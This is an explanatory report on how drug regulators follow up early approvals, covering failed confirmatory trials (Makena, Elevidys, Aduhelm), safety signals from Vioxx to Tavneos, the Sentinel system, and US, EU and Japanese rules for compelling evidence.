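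Makena was a hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. The FDA approved it based on a trial in which fewer women gave birth before 37 weeks, expecting that this would mean healthier babies. The confirmatory trial, which compared Makena with a placebo in 1,740 women, found no significant reduction in births before 35 weeks or in serious illness and death among the newborns.

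The company argued that most women in the second trial lived outside the United States and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. It wanted to keep the drug available for higher-risk women while it studied them further. Supporters added that these women had no other approved drug, though that makes a drug more valuable only if it works. The FDA's drug centre replied that it could not find a benefit in any group of women, including those at higher risk.

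The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena's approval in October 2020 but did not hold the hearing until October 2022, when its advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving the drug on the market. The agency made its final decision to withdraw approval in April 2023. This 30-month dispute over a finished trial was long, but it took up only a fifth of the time Makena was approved. Most of the rest was spent waiting for the trial.

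Withdrawing the approval of Pepaxto, a myeloma drug whose confirmatory trial slowed the cancer but suggested that patients died sooner, took seven months. Kaltenboeck and colleagues credit the FDA's new withdrawal powers for the speed, but the case itself probably explains some of it. A possible increase in deaths is a stronger reason to act than a lack of benefit. The maker, Oncopeptides, had also stopped selling the drug in the United States in October 2021 and asked the FDA to withdraw it. Three months later the company reversed its position, arguing that the extra deaths were concentrated among patients who had previously had a stem cell transplant and that others could still benefit. By the time it formally contested the withdrawal, it had little revenue to protect, and the delay put few patients at risk.

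### Weak results that did not end the approval

The FDA approved Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) in May 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. The confirmatory evidence, which arrived in 2024, did not show that patients on the drug were less likely to die or need a transplant. Some had suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA's advisers voted that the data did not support regular approval, and the agency refused to grant it.

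But the FDA also left the drug on sale while it considered more data. Ocaliva's maker, Intercept, argued that the trial's placebo group was no longer a proper comparison, since patients could leave the trial and get treatment from their own doctors. A comparison with untreated patients outside the trial favoured the drug, but this is weak evidence because patients weren't randomly assigned. Still, the problem with the placebo group was real, and the early approval had helped cause it.

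In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems, halted clinical trials of the drug and asked Intercept to withdraw it, which the company did that November. Kaltenboeck and colleagues regard it as an open question whether Ocaliva should have stayed on sale in the meantime. The approval was dangling, but the FDA did follow up, first refusing to convert it to full approval and then acting on new evidence. Until the withdrawal, however, patients with failing livers were taking a drug that could injure the liver, although the evidence that it helped them had weakened.

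Sarepta Therapeutics has tested the FDA's patience for longer. It makes drugs for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease in which boys gradually lose the ability to walk and usually die young. Their muscles lack a protein called dystrophin, and the drugs are meant to make the body produce a shortened version of it.

The surrogate for the company's first drug, Exondys 51 (eteplirsen), was the amount of dystrophin in the muscle. People with Becker muscular dystrophy, a milder disease, typically have 10 to 50 percent of the normal amount, in shortened form. Key FDA staff thought a drug would have to reach at least 10 percent to be reasonably likely to help. Exondys 51 produced less than 1 percent, and patients did no better on a six-minute walking test. The FDA approved it in 2016 over the objections of its own reviewers. Janet Woodcock, then head of the drug centre, judged that even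 a small increase in the protein was reasonably likely to help, and that the agency should be flexible about a fatal disease with no treatment for its cause.

Parents who supported the approval had a strong case against waiting, because a boy who loses muscle does not get it back, and a trial that ends in five years may end too late for him. Critics replied that this is a reason to run the trial quickly. Sarepta missed the deadline for confirmatory data on Exondys 51, and ten years after the approval it still sells the drug. In November 2025 it published confirmatory results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, the difference in stair climbing between patients taking them and patients on placebo was not statistically significant. These results make a benefit from Exondys 51 less likely, although the trials did not test it. Sarepta still plans to seek traditional approval for the two drugs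 it tested.

With Elevidys, the company's gene therapy for the same disease, the FDA had a finished trial and accepted it despite the result. The agency gave the therapy accelerated approval in 2023 for young children who could still walk. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys gained 2.6 points on the main measure, a 34-point scale of movement, and boys on placebo gained 1.9. The difference could easily have been due to chance. Some secondary measures improved, including the time boys took to get up from the floor and to walk or run ten metres, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that the researchers had not designed the trial to draw conclusions from these.

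Families argued that getting off the floor faster matters in a boy's daily life, regardless of the total score. The FDA agreed, and in June 2024 it converted the accelerated approval to a full one for patients who could walk and gave a new accelerated approval for those who could not. The families have a point, since the scale may not measure what they value most, but that should be settled before the trial. When a trial has several secondary measures, one or two may improve by chance, and a company or regulator that picks them out afterwards can present many failed trials as successes.

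Then several patients died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA, under new leadership, skipped its own withdrawal procedure and demanded that Sarepta stop shipping the drug. Parents campaigned to get it back, and the agency soon allowed treatment again for patients who could still walk. The accelerated approval for patients who could not walk ended in January 2026. Kaltenboeck and colleagues criticise the halt as abrupt, since the ordinary procedure gives families a chance to be heard and to prepare. It does, but it also gave Makena's maker thirty months before its drug was withdrawn.

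Elevidys also shows a limit of withdrawing a drug. Patients receive it in a single infusion that doctors cannot reverse. Sarepta had treated nearly 1,000 patients by the time of the dispute, and stopping shipments did nothing for them. Harm to these patients is the irreversible harm K in the earlier model.

### Aduhelm

The FDA gave Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm (aducanumab) accelerated approval in June 2021, after its advisers had voted against regular approval. The surrogate was the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Critics asked how a surrogate could justify approval when trials had already measured patients' thinking and memory directly and the results were unconvincing. Three advisers resigned. Few patients ever took the drug, because Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and Medicare restricted coverage.

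In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling Aduhelm and end the confirmatory trial before it finished. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or effectiveness and that it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments. The approval formally ended that November.

The FDA therefore lists Aduhelm as a withdrawn drug, although nobody acted on a bad result. Patients stopped being exposed to a doubtful drug, which is the purpose of withdrawal. But the follow-up trial will never show whether Aduhelm worked, so it was a source of knowledge about the drug in name only.

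### What happened to patients in the meantime

When a drug keeps its approval for years after a failed trial, the harm depends on how much doctors continue to prescribe it. Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, measured prescribing for five cancer indications that failed their confirmatory trials, using the electronic health records of 4,342 patients. Between approval and withdrawal, 26.1 percent of the treatments that eligible patients started involved a drug that later lost its approval for that use.

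The average includes a large drop, from 35.5 percent before the negative trial was published to 15.7 percent between publication and withdrawal.

| Drug and cancer | Before publication of the negative trial | Between publication and withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Atezolizumab, breast | 24.1% | 8.6% |
| Pembrolizumab, stomach | 71.4% | 38.6% |
| Atezolizumab, bladder | 39.7% | 12.8% |
| Nivolumab, liver | 55.6% | 20.3% |

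The fifth indication, nivolumab for small cell lung cancer, doesn't fit the table because its maker withdrew it four months before the trial appeared in a journal.

So doctors cut back well before the regulator acted. If use falls by more than half after publication, yearly harm does too, so a slow withdrawal does less harm than the earlier model suggests, because that model assumed constant yearly harm, but it still does some. Pembrolizumab kept its stomach cancer indication for about three years after the negative trial, and during that time doctors still used it in more than a third of eligible treatments. These patients did not necessarily fare worse than they would have on another drug, since the trials' failure to show an advantage over standard care does not establish harm.

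Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, describes a second study with a similar result. Catherine Hwang and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston used insurance data on 762,752 patients to track the use of three cancer drugs with four withdrawn indications among them. The withdrawals came between one month and 47 months after the bad news. Use of idelalisib, a PI3K inhibitor, and of atezolizumab for breast cancer had been rising before the warnings about them and fell afterwards.

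Neither study can show how much of the fall was due to doctors reading the trials. Insurers may have stopped paying for the drugs, and better treatments may have arrived in the same years. Both studies looked at drugs that stayed on sale for other uses, so doctors could still prescribe them for the withdrawn use. Some doctors had reason to keep prescribing romidepsin, because its failed trial had mixed several types of lymphoma and there was some evidence that the drug worked in certain types. Hwang and colleagues therefore expect doctors to keep using it for patients with those types.

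In Parikh and colleagues' data, however, the heaviest use came before publication, when doctors had no way of knowing that the trial would fail. Only an earlier trial result, not faster withdrawal, could have helped those patients.

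## What was learned from harms noticed in use

People also learn about a drug's dangers outside trials, when doctors and patients notice what happens in use. This starts on the first day of sales and can catch problems that nobody thought to study. AI developers learn from their releases in much the same way. How well this works depends heavily on the kind of harm.

### From a report to a warning

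If a patient turns yellow after starting a new drug, the patient or their doctor can report it to the FDA. This is called spontaneous reporting because neither is required to do it. Manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive. The FDA opened a new public dashboard for these reports in March 2026. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) analysed more than 32 million of these reports.

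A report becomes a "signal" when someone judges that the drug may be causing the harm and that the possibility is worth checking. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. A reviewer may spot several similar cases, or a computer may find that one reaction is reported unusually often. If liver failure makes up 5 percent of the reports about one drug and 0.5 percent of the reports about all others, the tenfold difference is worth investigating. An expert then checks whether any reports are duplicates, whether something else, such as a second medicine, could explain the reaction, and whether the label already mentions it. The remaining signals are ranked by how serious the harm is and how many people take the drug. Finally, assessors gather all the available evidence, including trials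 and health records, and decide whether the drug probably caused the harm.

The FDA received convincing reports of abnormal uterine bleeding in women taking oral blood thinners. Trials of these drugs had included few women of reproductive age. The agency checked health records, found that severe bleeding was more common in women taking the drugs than in other women, and added the risk to the labels.

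Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues studied what became of such signals in *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022). According to HealthDay (2022), they found 603 signals that the FDA had reported from 2008 to 2019. The agency had resolved 68.5 percent of them by December 2021, and 78 percent of the resolved ones led to regulatory action, nearly always a label change. Voluntary reports do change labels, but the FDA had acted on only just over half of all the signals, and almost a third were still open at least two years after it reported them.

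### Why reports cannot give a rate

A drug's risk is the number of people it harmed divided by the number who took it. The FDA can only estimate the number of users, from sales or prescriptions, and it can't count the people harmed because it doesn't know what share of harms were reported. Duke University (2020) lists substantial under-reporting, delays, and uneven report quality among the weaknesses of the reporting system.

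Suppose the FDA has 100 reports of a side effect. Between 200,000 and 400,000 people have taken the drug, and doctors reported between 1 and 10 percent of the cases. The true number of cases is then between 1,000 and 10,000, and the risk is between 1 in 400 and 1 in 20. Some of the 100 patients would have fallen ill even without the drug. Comparing two drugs by their reports is not much more reliable, because doctors may report more about a new drug, or about one that has been in the news.

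Reports can still reveal a drug's harm if that harm is rare enough among people not taking it. In an invented example, a million people take a painkiller for a year, and it raises their risk of both heart attack and liver failure.

| | Heart attack | Liver failure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases expected without the drug | 10,000 | 5 |
| Extra cases caused by the drug | 5,000 | 50 |
| Share of cases that doctors report | 0.5% | 40% |
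| Reports received | 75 | 22 |

The 22 reports of liver failure are alarming whatever share of cases doctors report, because only five cases in total would be expected without the drug. The 75 reports of heart attacks don't show that the drug is harmful, because a harmless drug would produce the same number if doctors reported 0.75 percent of heart attacks instead of 0.5 percent. A doctor with 100 patients on the drug has little reason to suspect it either, since one heart attack a year would be expected among them anyway and there would now be one or two. People therefore notice the liver failures, even though the drug causes a hundred times as many heart attacks.

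A randomised trial could detect an increase in heart attacks, but only if it were large. By the formula given earlier for deaths, detecting a 50 percent increase takes about 190 heart attacks, which means following some 15,000 people for a year. Most trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Among 1,000 patients followed for six months, about six heart attacks would be expected.

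Reports from doctors can reveal a harm quickly when the harm is unusual, as happened with the covid vaccines. Inflammation of the heart muscle is rare in young men, and doctors in Israel and the United States reported cases soon after second doses of the mRNA vaccines. Norén and colleagues describe how researchers compared the reports with the normal rate of the condition, confirmed the link in health records, and measured the risk fast enough for countries to adjust their vaccination programmes.

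### Vioxx

Vioxx (rofecoxib), a painkiller made by Merck, raised the risk of heart attacks, which doctors were already used to seeing in older patients. Earlier painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes, one of which helps protect the stomach lining. Vioxx mainly blocked the other, so Merck expected it to cause fewer ulcers. Before approval, some researchers had noticed a possible drawback, which was that the drug reduced the body's production of a substance that discourages blood clots without reducing one that promotes them.

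The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials, many for only weeks or months, and too few had heart attacks for anyone to judge the risk. An FDA reviewer wrote at the time that judging it would take more data.

Merck had already begun a larger trial, VIGOR, to show that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. It randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. When Bombardier and colleagues published the trial in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 2000, they included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The journal later issued an expression of concern about the three that were left out.

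VIGOR had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had protected patients' hearts, much as aspirin does. To explain the whole difference in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent four in five, far more than aspirin does. But with only 24 heart attacks in the trial, the true difference could have been much smaller, so Merck's explanation was possible. Whether or not it was right, patients choosing between the two drugs were less likely to have a heart attack on naproxen.

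Researchers outside Merck then examined health-plan records. Ray and colleagues reported in the Lancet in 2002 that, among patients in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, new users of high-dose Vioxx had nearly twice the risk of serious heart disease of people taking no painkiller of this type. They found no increase at ordinary doses. Solomon and colleagues reported in 2004 that, among older patients in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, the odds of a heart attack were 24 percent higher on Vioxx than on celecoxib, a similar drug.

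David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, did the largest of these studies with the health plan Kaiser Permanente. Among nearly 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers of this kind, the odds of serious heart disease were 59 percent higher on Vioxx than on celecoxib. People taking naproxen had no fewer heart attacks than people who had stopped taking such drugs, which undermined Merck's explanation of VIGOR.

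But doctors had chosen which drug each patient got, and the records did not reliably show who smoked or took over-the-counter aspirin, so Merck could argue that Vioxx users had been at higher risk from the start. A trial called APPROVe resolved the question. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel polyps, and had randomly assigned 2,586 people to take either an ordinary dose of the drug or a placebo for three years. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, and the rate was nearly twice as high in the Vioxx group. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide.

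| Step | Date | Time since approval |
|---|---|---|
| Merck learns the VIGOR results | March 2000 | 10 months |
| Label mentions the heart attacks in VIGOR | April 2002 | 2 years 11 months |
| Tennessee study published | October 2002 | 3 years 5 months |
| Pennsylvania and New Jersey study published | Spring 2004 | 5 years |
| Graham presents the Kaiser results | August 2004 | 5 years 3 months |
| Merck stops APPROVe and withdraws Vioxx | September 2004 | 5 years 4 months |

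Most of the delay came after the first strong warning. The FDA's advisers discussed VIGOR in February 2001, but the agency couldn't order Merck to change the label, and the two sides took another 14 months to agree on the wording. Graham's study took nearly three years. Merck never ran a trial mainly to measure the risk to the heart, so the decisive evidence came only when a trial about polyps happened to produce it.

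Someone could probably have identified the heart attack risk sooner by pooling the existing trials. Jüni and colleagues did this in the Lancet after Vioxx was withdrawn and found that, by the end of 2000, the pooled results already showed about twice as many heart attacks on Vioxx as on the alternatives. Many of those heart attacks occurred in VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, but the researchers found no clear sign that the result depended on that comparison.

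More than 20 million Americans had taken the drug by then. Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The range is wide because they had to apply risks measured in trials to millions of patients whose doses and health varied. In 2006 the GAO reviewed how the FDA handled drugs already on sale and found that the FDA had no clear process for deciding what to do about safety problems and little power to make companies study them.

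### Searching health records with Sentinel

After Vioxx, Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring the FDA to look for risks itself instead of waiting for reports. The agency built Sentinel, a system for searching insurance records, which began full operation in 2016.

A question for Sentinel has to be very specific. To check Vioxx today, an FDA scientist might ask whether people starting the drug had more heart attacks over the next year than similar people starting celecoxib. The scientist also chooses which billing codes count as a heart attack and which differences between patients to adjust for. Sentinel sends the same program to each insurer or health system that holds records, which runs it on its own data and sends back a summary. The summaries give the FDA the number of users, the number of heart attacks and an estimate of the relative risk, so it can calculate a rate, which it can't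 do with the reporting system.

Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) reports that 128.7 million people were adding new data in April 2024. For a popular drug, that is easily enough to find the 15,000 users and non-users in the heart attack example, but a new drug for a rare disease may have too few users. Over the three years, the FDA planned Sentinel studies for 12 drugs when it approved them. It had completed or closed four and was carrying out one. For the other seven, it was still checking whether enough people took the drug for a study.

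The FDA also used Sentinel to evaluate 11 safety signals that had emerged after approval. One began with a published report about a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low on nadolol, a beta-blocker used to treat a kind of birthmark. Sentinel helped show how often children took such drugs and how often this happened to them, and the FDA changed the labels. The FDA also learned where it could loosen rules. In June 2025, it drew partly on Sentinel data in deciding to end a special programme of blood-test monitoring for the schizophrenia drug clozapine, which spared patients a precaution the agency considers unnecessary.

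The FDA pays for the Operations Center, which had an incentive to choose flattering examples. Even so, its assessment contains little sign that Sentinel discovers harms by itself. When the FDA used the system to search widely for unexpected problems, only two analyses produced statistical alerts that it investigated, and it closed both without further evaluation. Norén and colleagues, who include an FDA scientist, cite a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019 in which only 2.9 percent were based on population data, and most of those had first come up elsewhere. Much of that period predates Sentinel, but they say that organisations still rely mainly on individual reports to spot new problems. Broad searches also produce many false alarms. In a European pilot using British records, reviewers dismissed more than 400 of about 500 statistical signals at the first check and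 found no new side effects among the rest.

Insurance records also leave out much of what a doctor would want to know. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* lists missing clinical detail and poor measures of other risk factors among the main reasons the FDA cannot use Sentinel for some questions. Adding more patients doesn't solve this, because if healthier people tend to choose a drug, even a study of ten million of them will give a precise but wrong estimate of its effects. *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* gives the example of hormone therapy after menopause. Observational studies suggested that it did not harm the heart, but large randomised trials then found more heart problems among the women who took it.

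### How often new drugs turn out to have safety problems

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They defined a safety event as a withdrawal over safety concerns, an FDA safety communication, or a new or strengthened boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a drug label. Over a median of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent, had at least one event. For those drugs, the first event came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

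Only three of the 222 drugs left the market for safety reasons, so learning from use nearly always led to a warning. The study counts harms that somebody found and the FDA acted on, so the 32 percent figure depends on detection as much as on danger. Drugs with accelerated approval had more safety events, as did drugs approved close to the FDA's review deadline. Both findings suggest that hurried decisions leave more harms to discover later, although drugs for very sick patients may also be more toxic.

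*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 of 52 new cancer drugs (69 percent) given accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020 later had a safety action, the first after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to a label's warnings, which Downing did not count, so the higher rate and shorter time do not show a worse record than Downing's. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 percent) had a boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal, over a shorter follow-up than Downing's. Similarly, *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* found that 69 percent of rare-disease drugs approved from 1999 to 2018 had some safety change to the label, but only 14.5 percent had a serious one.

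Mooghali and colleagues also found that the FDA took safety action on 12 of the 13 drugs whose confirmatory trials had to include safety analyses, compared with 24 of the other 39. Companies may have found more safety problems because they looked harder, or the FDA may have required safety analyses for drugs it was already worried about.

### Tavneos

The FDA approved Tavneos (avacopan) in October 2021 for a rare, severe disease in which the immune system attacks blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys. The agency granted regular approval based on one trial of 331 patients, although its own review team had advised against it and its outside advisers were divided. Because safety data were limited and there were signs of liver damage, the FDA required the safety study mentioned earlier, which had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients by autumn 2025. Amgen bought the drug's maker, ChemoCentryx,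 in 2022.

According to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), agency staff searched the company's safety database, medical journals and voluntary reports up to October 2024, and found 76 cases of liver injury possibly or probably caused by Tavneos. Of these patients, eight died and seven had vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small ducts that drain the liver disappear. Nobody had expected this syndrome from the drug.

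Like the liver failure in the earlier example, the syndrome is so rare that a handful of cases stands out. The required study, like any small trial, would probably have missed it even with all 300 patients. But the study could have measured how often more common liver problems occur, which is hard to estimate from reports. In its reply to the FDA, Amgen (2026) cites about 31 reported serious liver events for every 1,000 years of patient use. In the original trial, where researchers tested blood regularly, 5.4 percent of patients had serious liver abnormalities within about a year. The reports may be missing many cases, or the rate may fall over time because patients who tolerate the drug stay on it.

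The warning was slow to reach doctors. Amgen says it proposed adding the syndrome to the label in April 2024 and answered the FDA's questions that November, after which the agency took no action until it issued a public warning in March 2026. In May 2026, Amgen changed the label through a procedure it had not used in 2024, which let it make the change 30 days after filing.

The FDA proposed withdrawing Tavneos on 30 April 2026 after learning that the trial behind its approval had originally failed. The liver injuries were not the legal ground. In November 2019, ChemoCentryx staff who could see which patients had received the drug learned that its advantage in keeping the disease in remission for a year was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). They picked nine patients and sent their cases back to the doctor who judged the outcomes. He did not know which treatment each patient had received,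 but he changed five Tavneos patients' outcomes to sustained remission. The p-value fell to 0.01, and the company reported only that result.

The FDA found out through an expert's report describing all this, which entered the court record in May 2025 as part of a shareholder lawsuit against ChemoCentryx. No part of the follow-up the agency had ordered was designed to uncover it. The proposal now rests on the lack of good evidence that the drug works and on untrue statements in the application. The FDA adds that no risk to the liver is acceptable without a proven benefit.

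In July 2026, Amgen argued in response that the nine patients had been misclassified under the trial's own rules, that nobody altered the underlying medical data, and that the application contained no untrue statement, though it called the failure to tell the FDA unfortunate. It also had the Duke Clinical Research Institute reassess the outcomes. In that reassessment, 61.4 percent of Tavneos patients and 52.4 percent of the comparison group were in sustained remission. The result narrowly missed the threshold for showing that Tavneos was better, but it did show that Tavneos was not much worse. Amgen says this is enough, because patients on Tavneos took over 80 percent less of the steroids that the disease usually requires, and steroids can cause diabetes and fractures.

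That could be a real benefit for the roughly 3,500 Americans taking the drug in early 2026. But in 2016 the FDA told ChemoCentryx that it would not consider approval unless Tavneos proved better at one year, and Duke's count doesn't show that. The agency also argues that if a company could hide a failed result and keep selling the drug while it reanalysed the data, other companies would have a reason to do the same.

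Amgen has asked the FDA to drop the proposal or hold a hearing before outside advisers. A medical journal has retracted the paper reporting the trial (*FDA findings lead to medical journal paper retraction*, The Jerusalem Post). The European Union formally revoked its own approval in August 2026 (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*). Hilzenrath found that in the same month a federal database still listed the required safety study as delayed.

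## Which rules made follow-up work

Regulators have tried five main ways of making follow-up more reliable after an early approval. They can require the company to start its confirmatory trial before it sells the drug, take stronger powers over late trials and failed drugs, let approvals expire, tie payment to evidence, or set up a unit to review old approvals in public. Nobody has tested any of these by randomly choosing which drugs it applies to. The evidence comes from comparing drugs that happened to meet a condition with drugs that didn't, or the years before a rule with the years after it. In the United States, several of the changes came within about three years of one another, which makes their effects hard to separate.

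### Starting the trial before approval

Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA Explains When an Accelerated Approval Trial Is “Underway”* reports that some companies had not settled the design of their confirmatory trial or enrolled any patients more than a year after approval. Trials begun after approval took a median of 18.5 months to start, according to a 2023 JAMA study described in Precision Medicine Online's *With New Authorities, FDA Continuing to Balance Access, Uncertainty*.

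Congress responded in December 2022 by passing the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) as part of the federal budget. The law lets the FDA refuse accelerated approval until the confirmatory trial is under way, or set a date after approval by which the trial must begin. The FDA had already been demanding this of some companies, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. Richard Pazdur, then head of the agency's cancer centre, said he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even if the drug looked safe and effective (Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*).

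The FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) defines "under way", because a company could otherwise use the term when it had done very little. The trial must have a completion date that a diligent company could meet, the company's progress must make that date believable, and patients must have begun to enrol. Patients in a preliminary phase to choose the dose don't count. The FDA also wants companies to propose benchmarks, such as the number of patients recruited or hospitals taking part. If a company misses them, the agency will consider whether to delay approving the drug.

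When recruitment is likely to drop sharply once the drug is on sale, the FDA may insist that the trial enrol all its patients before approval. It may waive the requirement for some very rare diseases, or when the trial depends on an event that hasn't happened yet, such as an outbreak.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence on timing. It covers 102 cancer indications that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022 and had converted to regular approval by August 2024. The table gives the median number of years they took to convert.

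| Factor | Years to conversion if present | Years if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial under way at approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Priority review by the FDA | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Boxed warning at approval | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Low benefit in the trial behind the approval | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Longer survival in the confirmatory trial | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The gap in the first row remained when the researchers added withdrawn drugs, at 3.0 years against 6.0. The FDA's cancer centre found a similar gap in its own review, according to The Cancer Letter (2022). Conversion took 3.0 years with a trial under way and 5.0 without, while withdrawal took 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 without.

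These are correlations, and drug quality may partly explain them. The table also shows that better drugs converted faster, and a company that expects a good result has good reason to start its trial early. Tibau and colleagues compared one factor at a time, so they couldn't separate the effect of an early start from the effect of a better drug.

Still, the difference in start dates alone could produce a gap of this size. If every confirmatory trial takes four years, one that starts a year before approval ends three years after approval, while one that starts 18 months after approval ends five and a half years after. An earlier start therefore shortens the wait even if the company is no more eager to finish, so this condition has the most believable causal effect.

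The rule delays the benefits of good drugs if the company must postpone its launch until the trial begins. In the earlier worked example, cutting the time to removal from six years to three gained about 0.8. Each year of postponement would lose about 0.7 in benefits from good drugs, so the rule would do more harm than good if it delayed approval by more than about 14 months.

For a small company the delay could be much longer. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 Americans. The company planned to pay for its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, but it would receive the voucher only when Forzinity was approved. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that the FDA granted accelerated approval in September 2025 and let the company begin enrolment in early 2026.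 Enforcing the rule strictly could have prevented both the approval and the trial.

Starting a trial early also doesn't fix a weak endpoint. In a 2025 analysis in BMJ Oncology, the oncologist Ravi Parikh and a colleague found that companies were more likely to report on time and win conversion when the FDA let them use endpoints other than overall or progression-free survival. A regulator judged only on speed could therefore improve its record by accepting weaker endpoints. Parikh told Precision Medicine Online that the FDA's leniency looked "a bit random" and didn't seem to depend on how rare the disease was.

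### Powers to compel studies and withdraw drugs

The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), which Congress passed after Vioxx, gave the FDA the power to order safety studies and fine companies that fall behind on them. It also let the agency order label changes.

There is no good evidence that the law made companies finish their studies faster, though its effect is hard to measure. Most earlier studies had been voluntary, so comparing completion rates before and after the law would be misleading. Companies had fulfilled only about a third of the fiscal 2018 requirements after six to seven years.

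In 2022, FDORA gave the FDA the power to set a confirmatory trial's enrolment targets, protocol and completion date, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence enough* (2025) describes. A company that misses these targets may fail the legal test of due diligence, which would let the FDA use a faster procedure to withdraw the drug before the trial's result is known.

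The faster procedure addressed a complaint from the FDA, which had told the inspector general that withdrawing an accelerated approval was "lengthy and contentious" (Craven, 2022, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*). A company can still appeal, but the commissioner may now hand the decision to another senior official who took no part in proposing the withdrawal.

Only one company has contested a withdrawal under the new law. That case, over Pepaxto, took seven months, but the drug was already off the American market, so the case is weak evidence of how long a company with large sales could delay a withdrawal.

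The timing of withdrawals also weakens the case for crediting the law. Of the 35 accelerated approvals across all diseases that had ended by the inspector general's 2022 audit, 18 had ended since January 2021, according to Craven. The FDA achieved those withdrawals with its old powers. The new procedure could plausibly still make companies quicker to give up voluntarily, though nobody has measured this effect. A contest that allows seven more months of sales is worth less to them than one that allows thirty, as Makena's did.

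### Approvals that expire

In the European Union, a medicine approved early receives a conditional marketing authorisation, which lasts one year and must be renewed each year until the company has supplied the missing data (*Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases*). The scheme began in 2006, and the EU had granted 89 of these authorisations by the end of 2023, almost half of them in the last four years (*Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines*).

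*Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) covers the 26 cancer medicines that received conditional approval in those years. By the end of March 2025, 10 had converted to standard authorisation, 14 were still conditional and two were no longer authorised. The company gave up the authorisation for pralsetinib, and the myeloma drug belantamab mafodotin lost its authorisation after European regulators recommended against renewing it.

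Going by the dates in the study, roughly 70 annual renewals had fallen due for these medicines, and that was the only refusal. The yearly review may have helped in less visible ways, by reminding companies of their duties or giving regulators an occasion to ask for data, but it plainly did not force a quick decision. Four of the 14 medicines still conditional had passed the final deadline for their companies' data, one by three years. That one, trastuzumab deruxtecan, is a breast cancer drug that researchers count among the great successes of early approval, so a medicine can remain conditional for reasons unrelated to whether it works.

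The regulators also built in some of the wait by giving companies a median of almost four years to supply the last of the required data, and more than five years for nine of the medicines. A yearly renewal can't add much in the early years if the evidence that would justify refusing it isn't due until later.

Japan sets a firmer deadline for regenerative medicine, which includes treatments made from living cells. Since 2014, companies have been able to sell such a product for a limited term once they show that it is safe and can reasonably be expected to work. They must then collect data and apply again for full approval, as *Regulatory Convergence in Cell and Gene Therapy* describes.

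HeartSheet, one of the first products to use the scheme, consisted of sheets of cells grown from a patient's own muscle, which surgeons placed on the failing heart. Japan approved it in 2015. The company then had five years to show that it worked, using data from at least 60 treated patients and 120 others for comparison. Halfway through, the company had recruited fewer than ten, according to *Review Mechanisms for Advanced Medical Therapies in Japan and Thailand*. The authorities extended the deadline by three years, to September 2023. The company applied for full approval in time, but the product was found ineffective and left the market in 2024 (Hakariya, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025, *Japan's Conditional/Time‐Limited Early Approval System in Regenerative Medicine*).

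One clear advantage of the expiry date was that the company had to persuade the regulator to keep HeartSheet on the market, whereas the FDA had to build a case for removing Makena. But the process still took about nine years because the authorities used their power to extend the deadline. Meanwhile, patients were paying part of the cost of a treatment that didn't work.

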